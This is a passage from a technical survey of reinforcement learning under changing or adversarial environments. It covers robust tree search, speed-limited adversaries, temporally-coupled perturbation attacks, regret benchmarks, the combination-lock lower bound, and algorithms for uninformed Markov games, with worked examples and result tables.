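where $P_{t_0}$ is the snapshot and $P_{\text{worst}}$ leads to the worst next state for certain. The weight $\lambda$ is the budget divided by the distance between these two distributions, or 1 if the budget exceeds that distance.

This is a minimax search, the kind chess programs use. The paper starts from an environment that changes for no particular reason, but its algorithm solves the same kind of game against nature as a robust MDP. The limit on how fast the environment can change only determines which moves nature can make in response.

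RATS simplifies this game in two ways. It measures every future change from the current snapshot, ignoring where the environment was one step earlier. This makes the search too pessimistic. In the friction example, nature could choose 0.8 at step four and 1.25 at step five, even though the speed limit forbids that jump.

The formula for $\hat P$ can err in the other direction, because it doesn't always give the worst permitted distribution, although Lecarpentier and Rachelson state that it does. Suppose three states are worth 10, 1 and 0, and each is a distance of 1 from the others. The next state is equally likely to be either of the first two, and the budget is 0.25. The formula moves probability from both likely states to the third, which gives an expected value of 4.125. Moving the same total amount from only the state worth 10 uses the same budget and lowers the expected value to 3.

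The search also takes a lot of computation, because each extra level can multiply the size of the tree by the number of states times the number of actions. With a shallow tree, the accuracy of the rule of thumb matters a lot, because up to 53% of its error reaches the top at a discount factor of 0.9 and a depth of six.

### Two bridges

To test RATS, Lecarpentier and Rachelson placed an agent between two goals on a grid with holes. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1. The goal on the right is closer, so its discounted reward is higher with $\gamma = 0.9$. At first every move succeeds, but over time the agent becomes more likely to slip up or down when it moves left or right. A parameter $\epsilon$ controls where this happens. Only the bridge to the left goal becomes slippery when $\epsilon = 0$, only the bridge to the right goal when $\epsilon = 1$, and both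 to some degree for values in between.

They compared RATS, searching six steps ahead, with two other planners. One assumed that the current snapshot would last forever, and the other was given the entire future. The snapshot planner always set off to the right, while RATS always set off to the left, because the right-hand bridge could become dangerous. The snapshot planner therefore did well when only the left bridge became slippery and badly when only the right one did. The return from RATS depended less on $\epsilon$ than the snapshot planner's did.

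In the worst 5% of episodes, RATS had the highest average return of the three planners. It could beat even the planner that knew the future because that planner maximised its average over all episodes. However, the experiment had only 96 episodes, so the worst 5% is at most about five episodes.

The limit on the speed of change was also loose in this test. With $L_p = 1$ and neighbouring cells one unit apart, nature can shift the outcome of a move by two cells when RATS looks two steps ahead, enough to turn a step along the bridge into a fall. The experiment therefore shows the effect of planning for the worst case more than the benefit of knowing that change is slow.

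### Becoming less pessimistic

RATS stays equally cautious however long the agent has been in the environment, and it needs an exact model of current conditions. The method in *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has neither property. It also drops the limit on how fast the environment can change. Changes are abrupt, and the agent learns that something has changed but not what. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, treats knowing that something has changed and knowing what has changed as separate settings, since a monitor may detect a change without being able to measure it.

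The algorithm, ADA-MCTS, starts with a model of the old environment and trains a second model on data from the new one. The second model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. The agent draws several networks from this range and compares their predictions. If the predictions differ, the agent has too little data about that state and action. If the predictions all show a similarly wide spread of outcomes, the environment itself is unpredictable.

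The agent plans by simulating many possible futures. For each simulated move, it compares both kinds of uncertainty with their levels in the old model. If neither has risen by more than a set threshold, it draws the next state from the new model. Otherwise it assumes the move leads to the worst possible next state. This lets the agent plan normally in familiar parts of the environment and stay cautious elsewhere.

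Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS in three grid worlds where a move originally went the intended way 70% of the time, then changed this probability. The table gives average discounted rewards for the largest changes in each direction. "Ordinary search" is the same kind of simulated planning without the pessimism, and "old model" is the agent's estimate of the environment before the change.

| World and new chance of moving as intended | ADA-MCTS | RATS, old model | RATS, true model | Ordinary search, old model | Ordinary search, true model |
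|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 40% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 0.63 |
| Cliff, 100% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 40% | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.89 | −0.88 |
| Frozen lake, 100% | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.64 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Pessimism helps on the cliff and the lake when the ground becomes more slippery, but it greatly reduces the reward in every environment when moves become reliable. In that case, RATS with the old model gets no reward, while ADA-MCTS learns that the danger has gone and recovers much of the reward. Caution helps little on the bridge because no route there is safe.

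The comparison with RATS is not quite fair, because RATS could search only three steps ahead. Even with that limit, it took 20 to 25 seconds per decision, against 4 to 7 for ADA-MCTS. The ordinary search isn't a reliable benchmark either. A perfect planner with the true model would do at least as well on average as an agent that still has to learn, but ordinary search scored below ADA-MCTS in the first, third and fifth rows.

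### The speed limit in a game

A designer can reach the same restriction from the game side by limiting the adversary's moves. In the time-constrained robust MDPs of Zouitine and colleagues, a list of parameters $\psi$, such as masses and frictions, determines the transition probabilities. At each step the adversary adds a change $b$ whose size is at most $L$. The parameters become part of the game's state, and the Bellman equation becomes

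$$V(s,\psi) = \max_{\phi}\ \min_{\|b\| \le L}\ \sum_a \phi(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_{\psi+b}(s'|s,a)\,V(s',\psi+b)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ is the agent's mixture of actions. For the delivery robot, the state would be its position and the current friction, and the adversary's move would be a number between −0.05 and 0.05. Each change starts from the latest friction, so the jump from 0.8 to 1.25 that RATS permits can't happen here. The equation still has exactly one solution.

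To use that solution, the agent has to see $\psi$. A robot usually can't see the friction of the floor, which makes the game partially observable. Zouitine and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of agent. One saw the parameters, one saw the previous state and action as clues to them, and one saw only the current state. The researchers added the speed limit to RARL and to M2TD3, a robust training method whose adversary can otherwise change the parameters freely.

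They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set $L$ to 0.001. Since an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a parameter can cross its whole range in one episode. The table shows results for M2TD3 on four of the five simulated robots. The first number in each cell is the average reward against an adversary trained to exploit the finished agent within the speed limit. The second is the reward under the worst of 1,000 parameter settings that stay fixed throughout the episode.

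| Training | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, fixed parameters | 2,259 / −124 | 1,808 / −546 | 777 / 69 | 1,893 / 114 |
| No adversary, random parameters | 7,247 / 20 | 4,986 / 2,211 | 1,642 / 245 | 4,380 / 1,318 |
| Adversary without speed limit | 5,622 / 2,323 | 3,671 / 2,032 | 1,120 / 274 | 4,078 / 2,214 |
| Speed limit, agent sees state only | 7,181 / −271 | 6,516 / 3,287 | 2,511 / 333 | 4,964 / 2,604 |
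| Speed limit, agent also sees previous step | 6,502 / −243 | 6,377 / 3,467 | 3,047 / 289 | 5,724 / 2,476 |
| Speed limit, agent sees parameters | 7,268 / 121 | 7,507 / 4,273 | 3,386 / 169 | 5,344 / 711 |

When the interference changed slowly, agents trained with a limit on its speed beat those trained without one on all four robots. On the ant, though, training with random parameters worked about as well as training against any adversary.

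Under the worst fixed setting, the ant's reward falls from 2,323 after unrestricted training to −271 after training with the speed limit. A fixed setting is within the limit, which restricts how fast parameters change but not where they start. The reward probably falls because a slow adversary needs much of an episode to reach the worst setting, so agents spend little time there in training.

### Attacks that build up

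Speed limits can also apply to observation and action attacks. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, limit both the size of the perturbation $p_t$ and its change from one step to the next:

$$\|p_t\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$. An attacker that has pushed a reading as far as it can in one direction then needs ten steps to push it equally far in the other. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the second limit has no effect.

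Their training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of agent policies and a collection of attackers. Each round works as follows:

1. Every agent plays every attacker, which gives a table of average rewards.
2. The algorithm treats this table as a small zero-sum game and finds the minimax mixture for each side.
3. A new agent trains against attackers drawn from their mixture, a new attacker trains against agents drawn from theirs, and both join the collections.

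The result is a mixture of policies, which avoids RARL's endless circling in the two-box game. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD approaches the minimax solution if episodes have a fixed length, the number of actions is finite, and each new policy is close to a best response. The proof doesn't cover the robots in their experiments, which have continuous actions.

Under slowly changing observation attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier defence. Against slowly changing action attacks on a simulated humanoid, its advantage was 40%, compared with 17% when the attacks could change freely. Some of this advantage may come from longer training, because GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the agents trained with ATLA for only 2 to 10 million.

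Restricting the attacker sometimes made its attacks more damaging. One earlier defence, WocaR-PPO, did worst when $\bar\epsilon$ was 0.02 and improved as the limit became looser. A perfect attacker would do at least as well under a looser limit, since it could still use every slow attack. The learned attackers evidently failed to find the best attacks when they had more options. A steady push in one direction is hard for a walking robot to withstand, and the speed limit makes the search more likely to find such pushes. Tests against a supposedly unrestricted attacker can therefore overstate how robust an agent is.

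*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that must also keep a safety cost low. The attacker's speed limit rises at every step by a fraction $\alpha$ of the size of the last perturbation. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the attacker keeps its perturbation at the full size $\epsilon$, a limit that starts at $\epsilon/5$ reaches $2\epsilon$ after 18 steps and no longer constrains the attacker.

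TCRL estimates the worst-case safety cost directly, without training an attacker, and penalises rewards that follow a predictable pattern over time. In a task where a ball must run between two safety boundaries, the safety cost under attack was 1.6, compared with 29.3 for an agent trained against a cost-maximising attacker and 241.5 for an agent without robust training. But in all four tasks, the TCRL agent also earned more reward under attack than without one. An attacker meant to lower the reward would have done better not to attack, so these attacks were probably not the worst possible.

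### If the speed limit is wrong

Suppose the friction in the opening example can change by 0.1 per step. It could then be 0.6 at the bend, which would make the short route worth 5. A robot that assumes a limit of 0.05 takes the short route because it calculates a value of at least 7, although the long route would have guaranteed 6. If the robot instead assumes a limit of 0.1 when the true limit is 0.02, it takes the long route and gives up the short route, which is worth at least 8.2.

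A robot that measures the friction at every step can notice a change larger than the assumed limit, and replan if it hasn't yet reached the bend. An adversary that knows the limit therefore has a reason to stay within it until the robot reaches the bend, and then exceed it.

Designers often have no measurement to base the limit on. Zouitine and colleagues set it to the parameter range divided by the length of an episode. They also tested their agents with parameters that moved up to 100 times faster than in training. On all five robots, the agents that saw only the current state still scored higher than those trained without a speed limit, for example 7,530 against 4,180 on the half-cheetah. However, the parameters in this test moved at random, and fast random changes partly cancel out, like the gusts in Vinitsky and colleagues' wind example. The result therefore doesn't show how the agents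 would cope with an adversary that deliberately moved the parameters that fast.

A tight limit on the change per step rules out even one abrupt change in an otherwise constant run. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the total change over a run and lets the dynamics change only between episodes.

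## What can an agent learn if an adversary changes its environment every episode?

A limit on the environment's total change over a run matters most to an agent that keeps learning, because it determines how long old experience stays useful. Without a limit, an adversary can give the agent a different MDP every episode. Whether the agent can still learn then depends on which parts of the MDP the adversary can change and what the designer compares the agent with.

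Suppose there are $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The adversary sets the rewards and transitions before each episode. The agent sees only the states it reaches and the rewards it receives.

### Three kinds of regret

Let $V_k^\pi$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average in episode $k$, let $\pi_k$ be the policy the agent used in that episode, and let $V^*$ be the minimax value of the game. Researchers measure the agent's shortfall in three ways:

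| Measure | Benchmark | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic regret | The best policy for each episode | $\sum_k \big(\max_\pi V_k^\pi - V_k^{\pi_k}\big)$ |
| External regret | The best single policy for all episodes | $\max_\pi \sum_k \big(V_k^\pi - V_k^{\pi_k}\big)$ |
| Nash-value regret | The minimax value | $\sum_k \big(V^* - V_k^{\pi_k}\big)$ |

Dynamic regret is never smaller than external regret, because the best policy for each episode earns at least as much as the best single policy. External regret is never smaller than Nash-value regret, because the best single policy earns at least as much as a minimax policy, which earns at least $V^*$ in every episode.

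Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, give an example that separates all three. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Let a win pay 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and let there be 1,000 games. The best action in each game earns 1,000. The best single action is paper, which wins 500 games and draws the rest. The minimax value is 0, and an agent that picks each action a third of the time earns 0 on average. Its dynamic regret is therefore 1,000, its external regret 500 and its Nash-value regret 0. (External regret takes the opponent's moves as given, whereas policy regret does not.)

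An agent learns, by any of these measures, if its regret grows more slowly than $K$, because its average regret per episode then shrinks to zero. After 1,000,000 episodes, a regret of $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode, and a regret of $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP, so they are useful for comparing bounds but not for predicting an agent's actual regret.

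No agent can keep its dynamic regret low against an unrestricted adversary. If the adversary in the two-box game chooses by tossing a coin, every agent gets half the rewards on average, while the best choice for each round always wins, so the average dynamic regret is $K/2$. Low external regret is a more realistic goal here, because always opening the same box also wins only about half the time.

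### Hostile rewards

If the adversary can change only the rewards, an agent can achieve low external regret. Early work by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005 and 2009) showed this for agents that find out afterwards what reward every action would have given.

The reason is that fixed transitions make a policy's path through the MDP equally likely in every episode. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. The policy's total over all episodes is

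$$\sum_k V_k^\pi = \sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a) \sum_k r_{k,h}(s,a)$$

The adversary can influence only the inner sums, and there is one for each combination of step, state and action. With 20 steps, two states per step and two actions, the agent has 80 sums to estimate, and these determine which of about a trillion deterministic policies is best. What the agent learns about an action's reward under one policy also applies to every other policy that uses the action.

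The agent still sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. Yu and Sra (2019), in *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation*, describe Exp3, the standard method for a problem with a single state. After each round, Exp3 estimates the chosen action's reward by dividing the reward received by the probability of choosing that action, and it sets the estimates for all other actions to 0. If an action has a probability of 0.1 and gives a reward of 1, its estimate is 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the others, which averages to the correct value of 1. Exp3 then makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma \times \text{total estimate})$, where $\gamma$ is a small number. Better actions become more likely, but the choice stays random, so an adversary can't predict it.

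Over $T$ rounds with $A$ actions, Exp3's regret is at most $2\sqrt{TA\log A}$. In 1,000 rounds of the two-box game, Exp3 therefore wins on average at most about 75 fewer rewards than it would by always choosing the better box, no matter how an oblivious adversary places the rewards.

In an MDP with many states, the agent also has to learn the transitions. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a bound of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$ for this case, where $S$ is the number of states. The best possible bound for an MDP that never changes is $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, so rewards chosen by an adversary increase the bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

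Yu and Sra proposed running a separate bandit algorithm, such as Exp3, in every state when the adversary can change the transitions too, but their proof that this achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ has a gap. The algorithm in a given state learns only from episodes in which the agent reaches that state. When transitions change, those may not be the episodes in which the best policy would have reached it. In a 2020 paper with Tian and colleagues, Yu and Sra proved that no algorithm can achieve what they had claimed.

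### A combination lock

The proof uses an MDP that works like a combination lock. In a slightly simplified version, the agent passes through a series of rooms and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1, in each. At every step there are two rooms, also numbered 0 and 1. The rules are as follows:

1. A secret code $x_1, \dots, x_H$ of zeros and ones stays the same in all episodes. In room 0 at step $h$ the right button is $x_h$, and in room 1 it is the other one.
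2. Before each episode, the adversary tosses a coin for every step to decide which of the two rooms is "live" and which is "dead". The agent can't see the result, but it always starts in a live room.
3. The right button in a live room leads to the next live room. The wrong button, or any button in a dead room, leads to the next dead room.
4. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability $\frac12$ if it is in the live room, and with probability $\frac12 - \epsilon$ if it is in the dead one.

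One fixed policy opens the lock in every episode, because the right button depends only on the code and the room number. External regret compares the agent with this policy.

If the live rooms never changed, the agent could easily open the lock by trying each button in each room to map the corridor, then comparing the rewards in the two final rooms. But when new coin tosses choose the live rooms every episode, the map is useless. Whether the next room is live or dead, its number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent sees a random sequence of room numbers whichever buttons it presses. The only informative signal is the final reward, which depends on getting all $H$ buttons right, so an agent that gets 19 out of 20 right does no better than one that gets none right.

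Each episode is therefore a single guess at one of $2^H$ codes, and the problem is as hard as a bandit problem with $2^H$ actions. Because the reward is noisy, the agent needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ tries to tell whether a code is right, or $2^H/\epsilon^2$ tries for all of them. The adversary can set $\epsilon = \sqrt{2^H/K}$, up to a maximum of ¼, so that this search takes up all $K$ episodes. The agent then loses about $\epsilon$ in a fixed share of the episodes, and its external regret is at least of order

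$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\big\}$$

With $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ episodes and $H = 10$, the regret is of order 32,000. With $H = 20$, there are more than a million codes and the regret is of order $K$, so the agent has learned almost nothing.

This adversary is oblivious, since it could toss all its coins before the first episode. Unlimited computing power and a perfect memory wouldn't help the agent, because the data don't contain the information it needs. The same argument applies if the adversary is a player in a Markov game, and Tian and colleagues show that it can produce all the lock's transitions with four actions per step.

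Seeing the opponent's actions doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that external regret can still be of order $\min\{K, 2^H\}/H$ when the opponent picks one of just $H$ policies at random in each episode. The agent sees what the opponent did along one path, but to evaluate a different policy it needs to know what the opponent would have done on other paths. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$. However, they show that even then the computation is intractable in general.

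### Limiting the total change

The lock works because the adversary can rewrite the transitions in every episode. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out by limiting the total change. They consider one long run of $T$ steps without episodes and define two budgets:

$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} |r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \|p_{t+1}(\cdot|s,a) - p_t(\cdot|s,a)\|_1$$

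The rewards and transitions may change gradually or all at once, as long as the total change in each stays within its budget. Cheung and colleagues' algorithm estimates both from a "sliding window" of the most recent steps. It then assumes that the most favourable MDP consistent with these data is the true one, and follows the best policy for it. This optimism makes the agent explore, because an action it has rarely tried could still turn out to be good.

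Estimates from a plain sliding window can be very inaccurate when transitions change. Suppose a door between two rooms opens with the left lever on some days and the right lever on others. The agent could get through on any day, but its window may contain only failures, because it tried the left lever on days when the right one worked and the right lever on days when the left one worked. The estimated MDP then has almost no connection between the rooms, even though the true MDP always had one. Cheung and colleagues therefore widen the set of MDPs that the agent treats as possible, so that it includes some in which the door opens easily.

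The resulting dynamic regret is of order $(B_r+B_p)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the MDP and on how long it takes to get from one state to another. A second version uses a bandit algorithm to tune the first and achieves the same bound without needing the budgets as input.

### When to restart

An agent can also forget by periodically discarding everything it has learned. Suppose the $K$ episodes divide into $L$ stretches, each with fixed rules, and the agent restarts every $W$ episodes. Learning from scratch adds regret of about $\sqrt{W}$ after each restart, or $K/\sqrt{W}$ in total. Each change of rules can also spoil up to $W$ episodes before the next restart, which adds at most about $LW$. The total is smallest when $W$ is about $(K/L)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $L^{1/3}K^{2/3}$.

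An agent that restarted exactly when the rules changed would do better. It would face $L$ stretches averaging $K/L$ episodes, so its regret would be of order $L\sqrt{K/L} = \sqrt{LK}$. With ten stretches in 1,000,000 episodes, this is about 3,200, compared with 21,500 for restarts on a fixed schedule.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, achieve the lower figure without knowing when the rules change or how often. Their method, MASTER, can use many existing learning algorithms as its base. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) describes it as a random schedule of copies combined with two tests for change. It works like this:

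1. The base algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of what the best policy could earn. If nothing changes, the average gap between this estimate and the agent's actual reward shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ episodes.
2. At random times, MASTER starts fresh copies of the base algorithm with different planned durations. The copy with the shortest planned duration chooses the policy and learns from the result, while the others wait.
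3. The first test looks for a copy that earns clearly more than earlier estimates allowed. This happens when a policy that the agent had given up on has improved.
4. The second test looks for rewards that fall too far below the current estimates, a sign that conditions have got worse.
5. If either test detects a change, MASTER discards all its copies and starts again.

The copies need different durations because the agent can detect large changes sooner than small ones. It can distinguish a change of 0.1 in the average reward from noise after roughly 100 episodes, but a change of 0.01 takes roughly 10,000. If long copies could block short ones, the agent would notice large changes too late.

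For episodic problems, the dynamic regret of MASTER is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LK},\ \Delta^{1/3}K^{2/3} + \sqrt{K}\big\}$$

where $\Delta$ measures the total amount of change. The second term covers environments that drift a little in every episode, for which $L$ would be as large as $K$. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on $K$, $L$ and $\Delta$, even if it knows $L$ and $\Delta$ in advance. In a single long run without episodes, MASTER needs to know how hard it can be to get from one state to another. Without that knowledge, it incurs an extra regret of order $T^{3/4}$.

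The combination lock is consistent with the bound because the adversary changes the rules in every episode, so $L$ equals $K$ and the bound allows regret of order $K$. Wei and Luo also assume that the environment fixes its whole sequence in advance, so the guarantee holds only for an oblivious adversary. An adversary that reacted to the agent could wait until the agent had settled on a policy and then change the rules.

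### Limiting the number of corrupted episodes

Restarting makes sense if a change is permanent. If an attacker tampers with a few episodes and the environment then returns to normal, the agent's old experience is still valid, so discarding it is a waste.

An attacker who alters rewards can steer an agent to a chosen policy. Yu and Sra's attacker does this by setting the reward to 0 whenever the agent departs from that policy. They show that if the agent's regret in an ordinary MDP grows only like $\log K$, about $\log K$ interventions are enough to make it follow the attacker's policy almost all the time.

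*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris et al., 2019) considers a fixed MDP in which an adversary can alter rewards and transitions in up to $M$ episodes. Its algorithm doesn't need $M$ as an input. In the worst case, the algorithm's regret is of order $M\sqrt{K} + M^2$. If the best action in each state is better than the others by a margin $g$, the regret can be as low as $M/g$.

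Wei and Luo compare this with their own bound. Tampering with $M$ separate episodes changes the rules at most $2M$ times, at the start and end of each tampered episode. The table shows the worst-case bounds for 1,000,000 episodes.

| What the adversary does | Bound from counting changes | Bound from counting corrupted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers with 100 scattered episodes | 14,000 | 110,000 |
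| Changes the rules once, halfway through | 1,400 | No useful guarantee |
| Changes the rules in every episode | No useful guarantee | No useful guarantee |

A clear margin could reverse the order in the first row. With $g = 0.1$, the figure for 100 corrupted episodes falls to about 1,000.

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes the product $M\sqrt{K}$, so that corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Its algorithm estimates the value of every policy in a given set to within $\epsilon + C\epsilon^2$, where $C$ is the total amount of corruption. An accuracy of $\epsilon = 0.01$ normally takes about 10,000 episodes. If 100 of those are corrupt, they make up 1% of the data and can shift an average by about 0.01, which matches the $C\epsilon^2$ term. The agent can therefore reduce the effect of corruption by collecting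 more data, as long as the total amount of corruption doesn't grow too.

### Competing with the minimax value

A designer who can't assume any limit on the adversary can compare the agent with the minimax value, which can be a much easier standard to meet. In the game version of the lock, for example, the adversary could always send the agent to the worse final room, so the minimax value is at most the reward in that room. An agent that never opens the lock still earns this much, and therefore has no Nash-value regret.

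Tian and colleagues study the case in which the agent can't see the opponent's action $b$, and so can't learn the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a,b)$ however long it plays. Their algorithm, V-ol, doesn't need these probabilities. It keeps a value estimate for each step and state, and uses a method like Exp3 at each one to choose the agent's action. After each action, it gives this method the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The opponent's hidden choices can then be treated as rewards chosen by an adversary, which the method can handle.

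V-ol has to decide how much weight to give to recent experience, which it does through a number $G \ge 1$. Leaving out the size of the game, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{GK} + \frac{K}{G}$$

With $G = 1$, the setting in an earlier algorithm for training both players, the second term is $K$, so the bound is useless. Increasing $G$ gives more weight to recent experience, which shrinks the second term but raises the first because the estimates become noisier. The two terms are equal at $G = K^{1/3}$, which gives a Nash-value regret of order $K^{2/3}$.

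The V-ol bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. If the agent can see the opponent's actions, a version of Q-learning achieves a regret of order $\sqrt{BK}$, where $B$ is the number of actions available to the opponent. This is better when $B$ is small, but five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so $B$ is 100,000. For 1,000,000 episodes, the Q-learning bound is then over 300,000, while the V-ol bound is 10,000. An agent with many opponents can therefore have a better guarantee if it ignores their actions and uses only the results.

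### A benchmark that depends on the opponent

Nash-value regret does not penalize an agent for failing to exploit a weak opponent. Against an opponent who always plays rock, an agent that chooses at random has a Nash-value regret of 0, although it could win every game by playing paper. The regret bound for the algorithm of Tian and colleagues was also of order $K^{2/3}$ against such an opponent, which is weaker than the external regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ that algorithms for ordinary MDPs achieve.

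In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, proposed a benchmark between the two, the empirical Nash value. It is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent can use, in each state, only the policies it actually used there during the $K$ episodes:

$$V_h^{\text{emp}}(s) = \max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu \in \{\nu^1, \dots, \nu^K\}} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu,\, b\sim\nu}\Big[r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'|s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\text{emp}}(s')\Big]$$

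Here $\mu$ is the agent's mixture of actions in state $s$, and $\nu^k$ is the opponent's mixture there in episode $k$. Since the opponent has fewer options than in the full game, the empirical value is at least as high as the minimax value.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent used only rock and paper. The best mixture against these two is paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns an average of ⅓ against either. The benchmark for 1,000 games is therefore 333, compared with 0 for the minimax value and 500 for always playing paper. If the opponent had played only rock, the minimum would be taken over rock alone, and the benchmark would be 1,000, the reward for always playing paper. Empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret when the opponent never changes its policy.

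Liu and colleagues' February algorithm has an empirical Nash-value regret of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\}$$

where $L$ is now the number of stretches in which the opponent keeps the same policy. $C$ adds up how far the opponent's policy is, in each step it plays, from one fixed minimax mixture of the policies it used. For a fixed opponent, $C$ is 0 and the regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$. For an opponent that changes constantly, $C$ can be of order $K$ and the regret is again $K^{2/3}$. An opponent that switches only once may also have a $C$ of order $K$, but then $L$ is 2 and the second term keeps the regret low.

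The algorithm divides the visits to each state into periods and runs a new bandit algorithm in each. A number $\eta$ controls how much longer each period is than the last, so a smaller $\eta$ means more frequent restarts. The right $\eta$ depends on $C$, which the agent doesn't know, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. It starts with $\eta = 1/H$, which suits an opponent that doesn't change.
2. After every episode, it adds up the difference between the reward it expected, using optimistic estimates, and the reward it received. If the total exceeds what an unchanging opponent could plausibly cause, the opponent must have switched policies, and the algorithm starts afresh with the same $\eta$.
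3. After four such alarms, it tries $\eta = 1/(4H)$, which suits a more changeable opponent.
4. If the total then exceeds the new limit as well, it goes back to $\eta = 1/H$ for 16 more alarms, then tries $1/(16H)$, and so on.

If the opponent switches only a few times, the algorithm never moves far down this list. If the opponent switches constantly, the alarms soon use up each batch, and the algorithm settles on a small enough $\eta$.

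### Estimates that lag behind

The worst-case bound stayed at $K^{2/3}$ until November 2026, when *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method with a better bound. The paper also showed why it is hard to improve the bound with methods that learn separately in each state.

Their example is a two-step game with losses instead of rewards. In every round, the agent's first action takes it to the same state, where it has only one action. Suppose there are 1,000,000 rounds, and the opponent causes no loss in the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000.

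The learner at the first step doesn't use the loss at the second step directly. It uses the second state's estimate, which is the average loss there so far. After $j$ rounds of loss, this average is

$$\frac{j}{990{,}000 + j}$$

The average reaches only 0.01 by the final round, so the estimates passed back during the last 10,000 rounds add up to at most 100 (in fact about 50), while the agent loses 10,000. Even if another first action had led to a safe state, the learner would have had almost no reason to try it.

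Relying on recent rounds shortens the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the agent uses about $W$ rounds, it can lose about $W$ after a late change and loses about $K/\sqrt{W}$ by relearning from so few rounds. The best choice is $W = K^{2/3}$, or 10,000 rounds, which makes both losses 10,000. This is the same trade-off as for restarts on a fixed schedule. Liu and colleagues prove that the February method can't avoid it with any fixed $\eta$, even if the opponent is oblivious and changes its policy at most once.

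The November algorithm avoids the lag by not averaging losses into one estimate per state. It keeps a large collection of candidate tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss in every state after the first step. Each candidate also has its own policy, which learns as if the predictions were true. After an episode, the algorithm gives each candidate a penalty at every step, based on

$$\text{loss at this step} + \text{predicted loss from the next state} - \text{predicted loss from this state}$$

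In the example, a candidate that predicts no loss in the second state receives a penalty of 1 in each of the last 10,000 rounds, and the 990,000 earlier rounds don't dilute these penalties. Summing one candidate's penalties over a whole episode cancels the predictions and leaves only the real loss, so an outdated prediction can't hide a loss.

The cancellation is no longer exact when the agent mixes the policies of many candidates. In each episode, the algorithm therefore chooses the mixture in every state to keep the discrepancy small whatever transitions the opponent causes. This is a worst-case calculation like the one in a robust MDP, but it is used to keep the agent's feedback accurate.

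The resulting regret, again measured against the empirical Nash value, is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $S$ is the total number of states across all steps. For 1,000,000 episodes, the factor that depends on $K$ falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can improve on the dependence on $K$ and $A$, although the bound is a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$ above the best lower bound. The opponent may know the algorithm, adapt to everything that has happened and see the agent's policy for the coming episode before choosing its own, but it can't predict the agent's random draws. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 to develop parts of the algorithm and the proofs.

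The algorithm isn't practical, because it has to store and update every candidate, and there can be as many as $(HK+1)^S$. That is about $10^{63}$ candidates for a game with two steps, ten states and 1,000,000 episodes. The February algorithm and V-ol store only a few numbers per state and action, but their worst-case guarantee is $K^{2/3}$. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve $\sqrt{K}$ is an open question.

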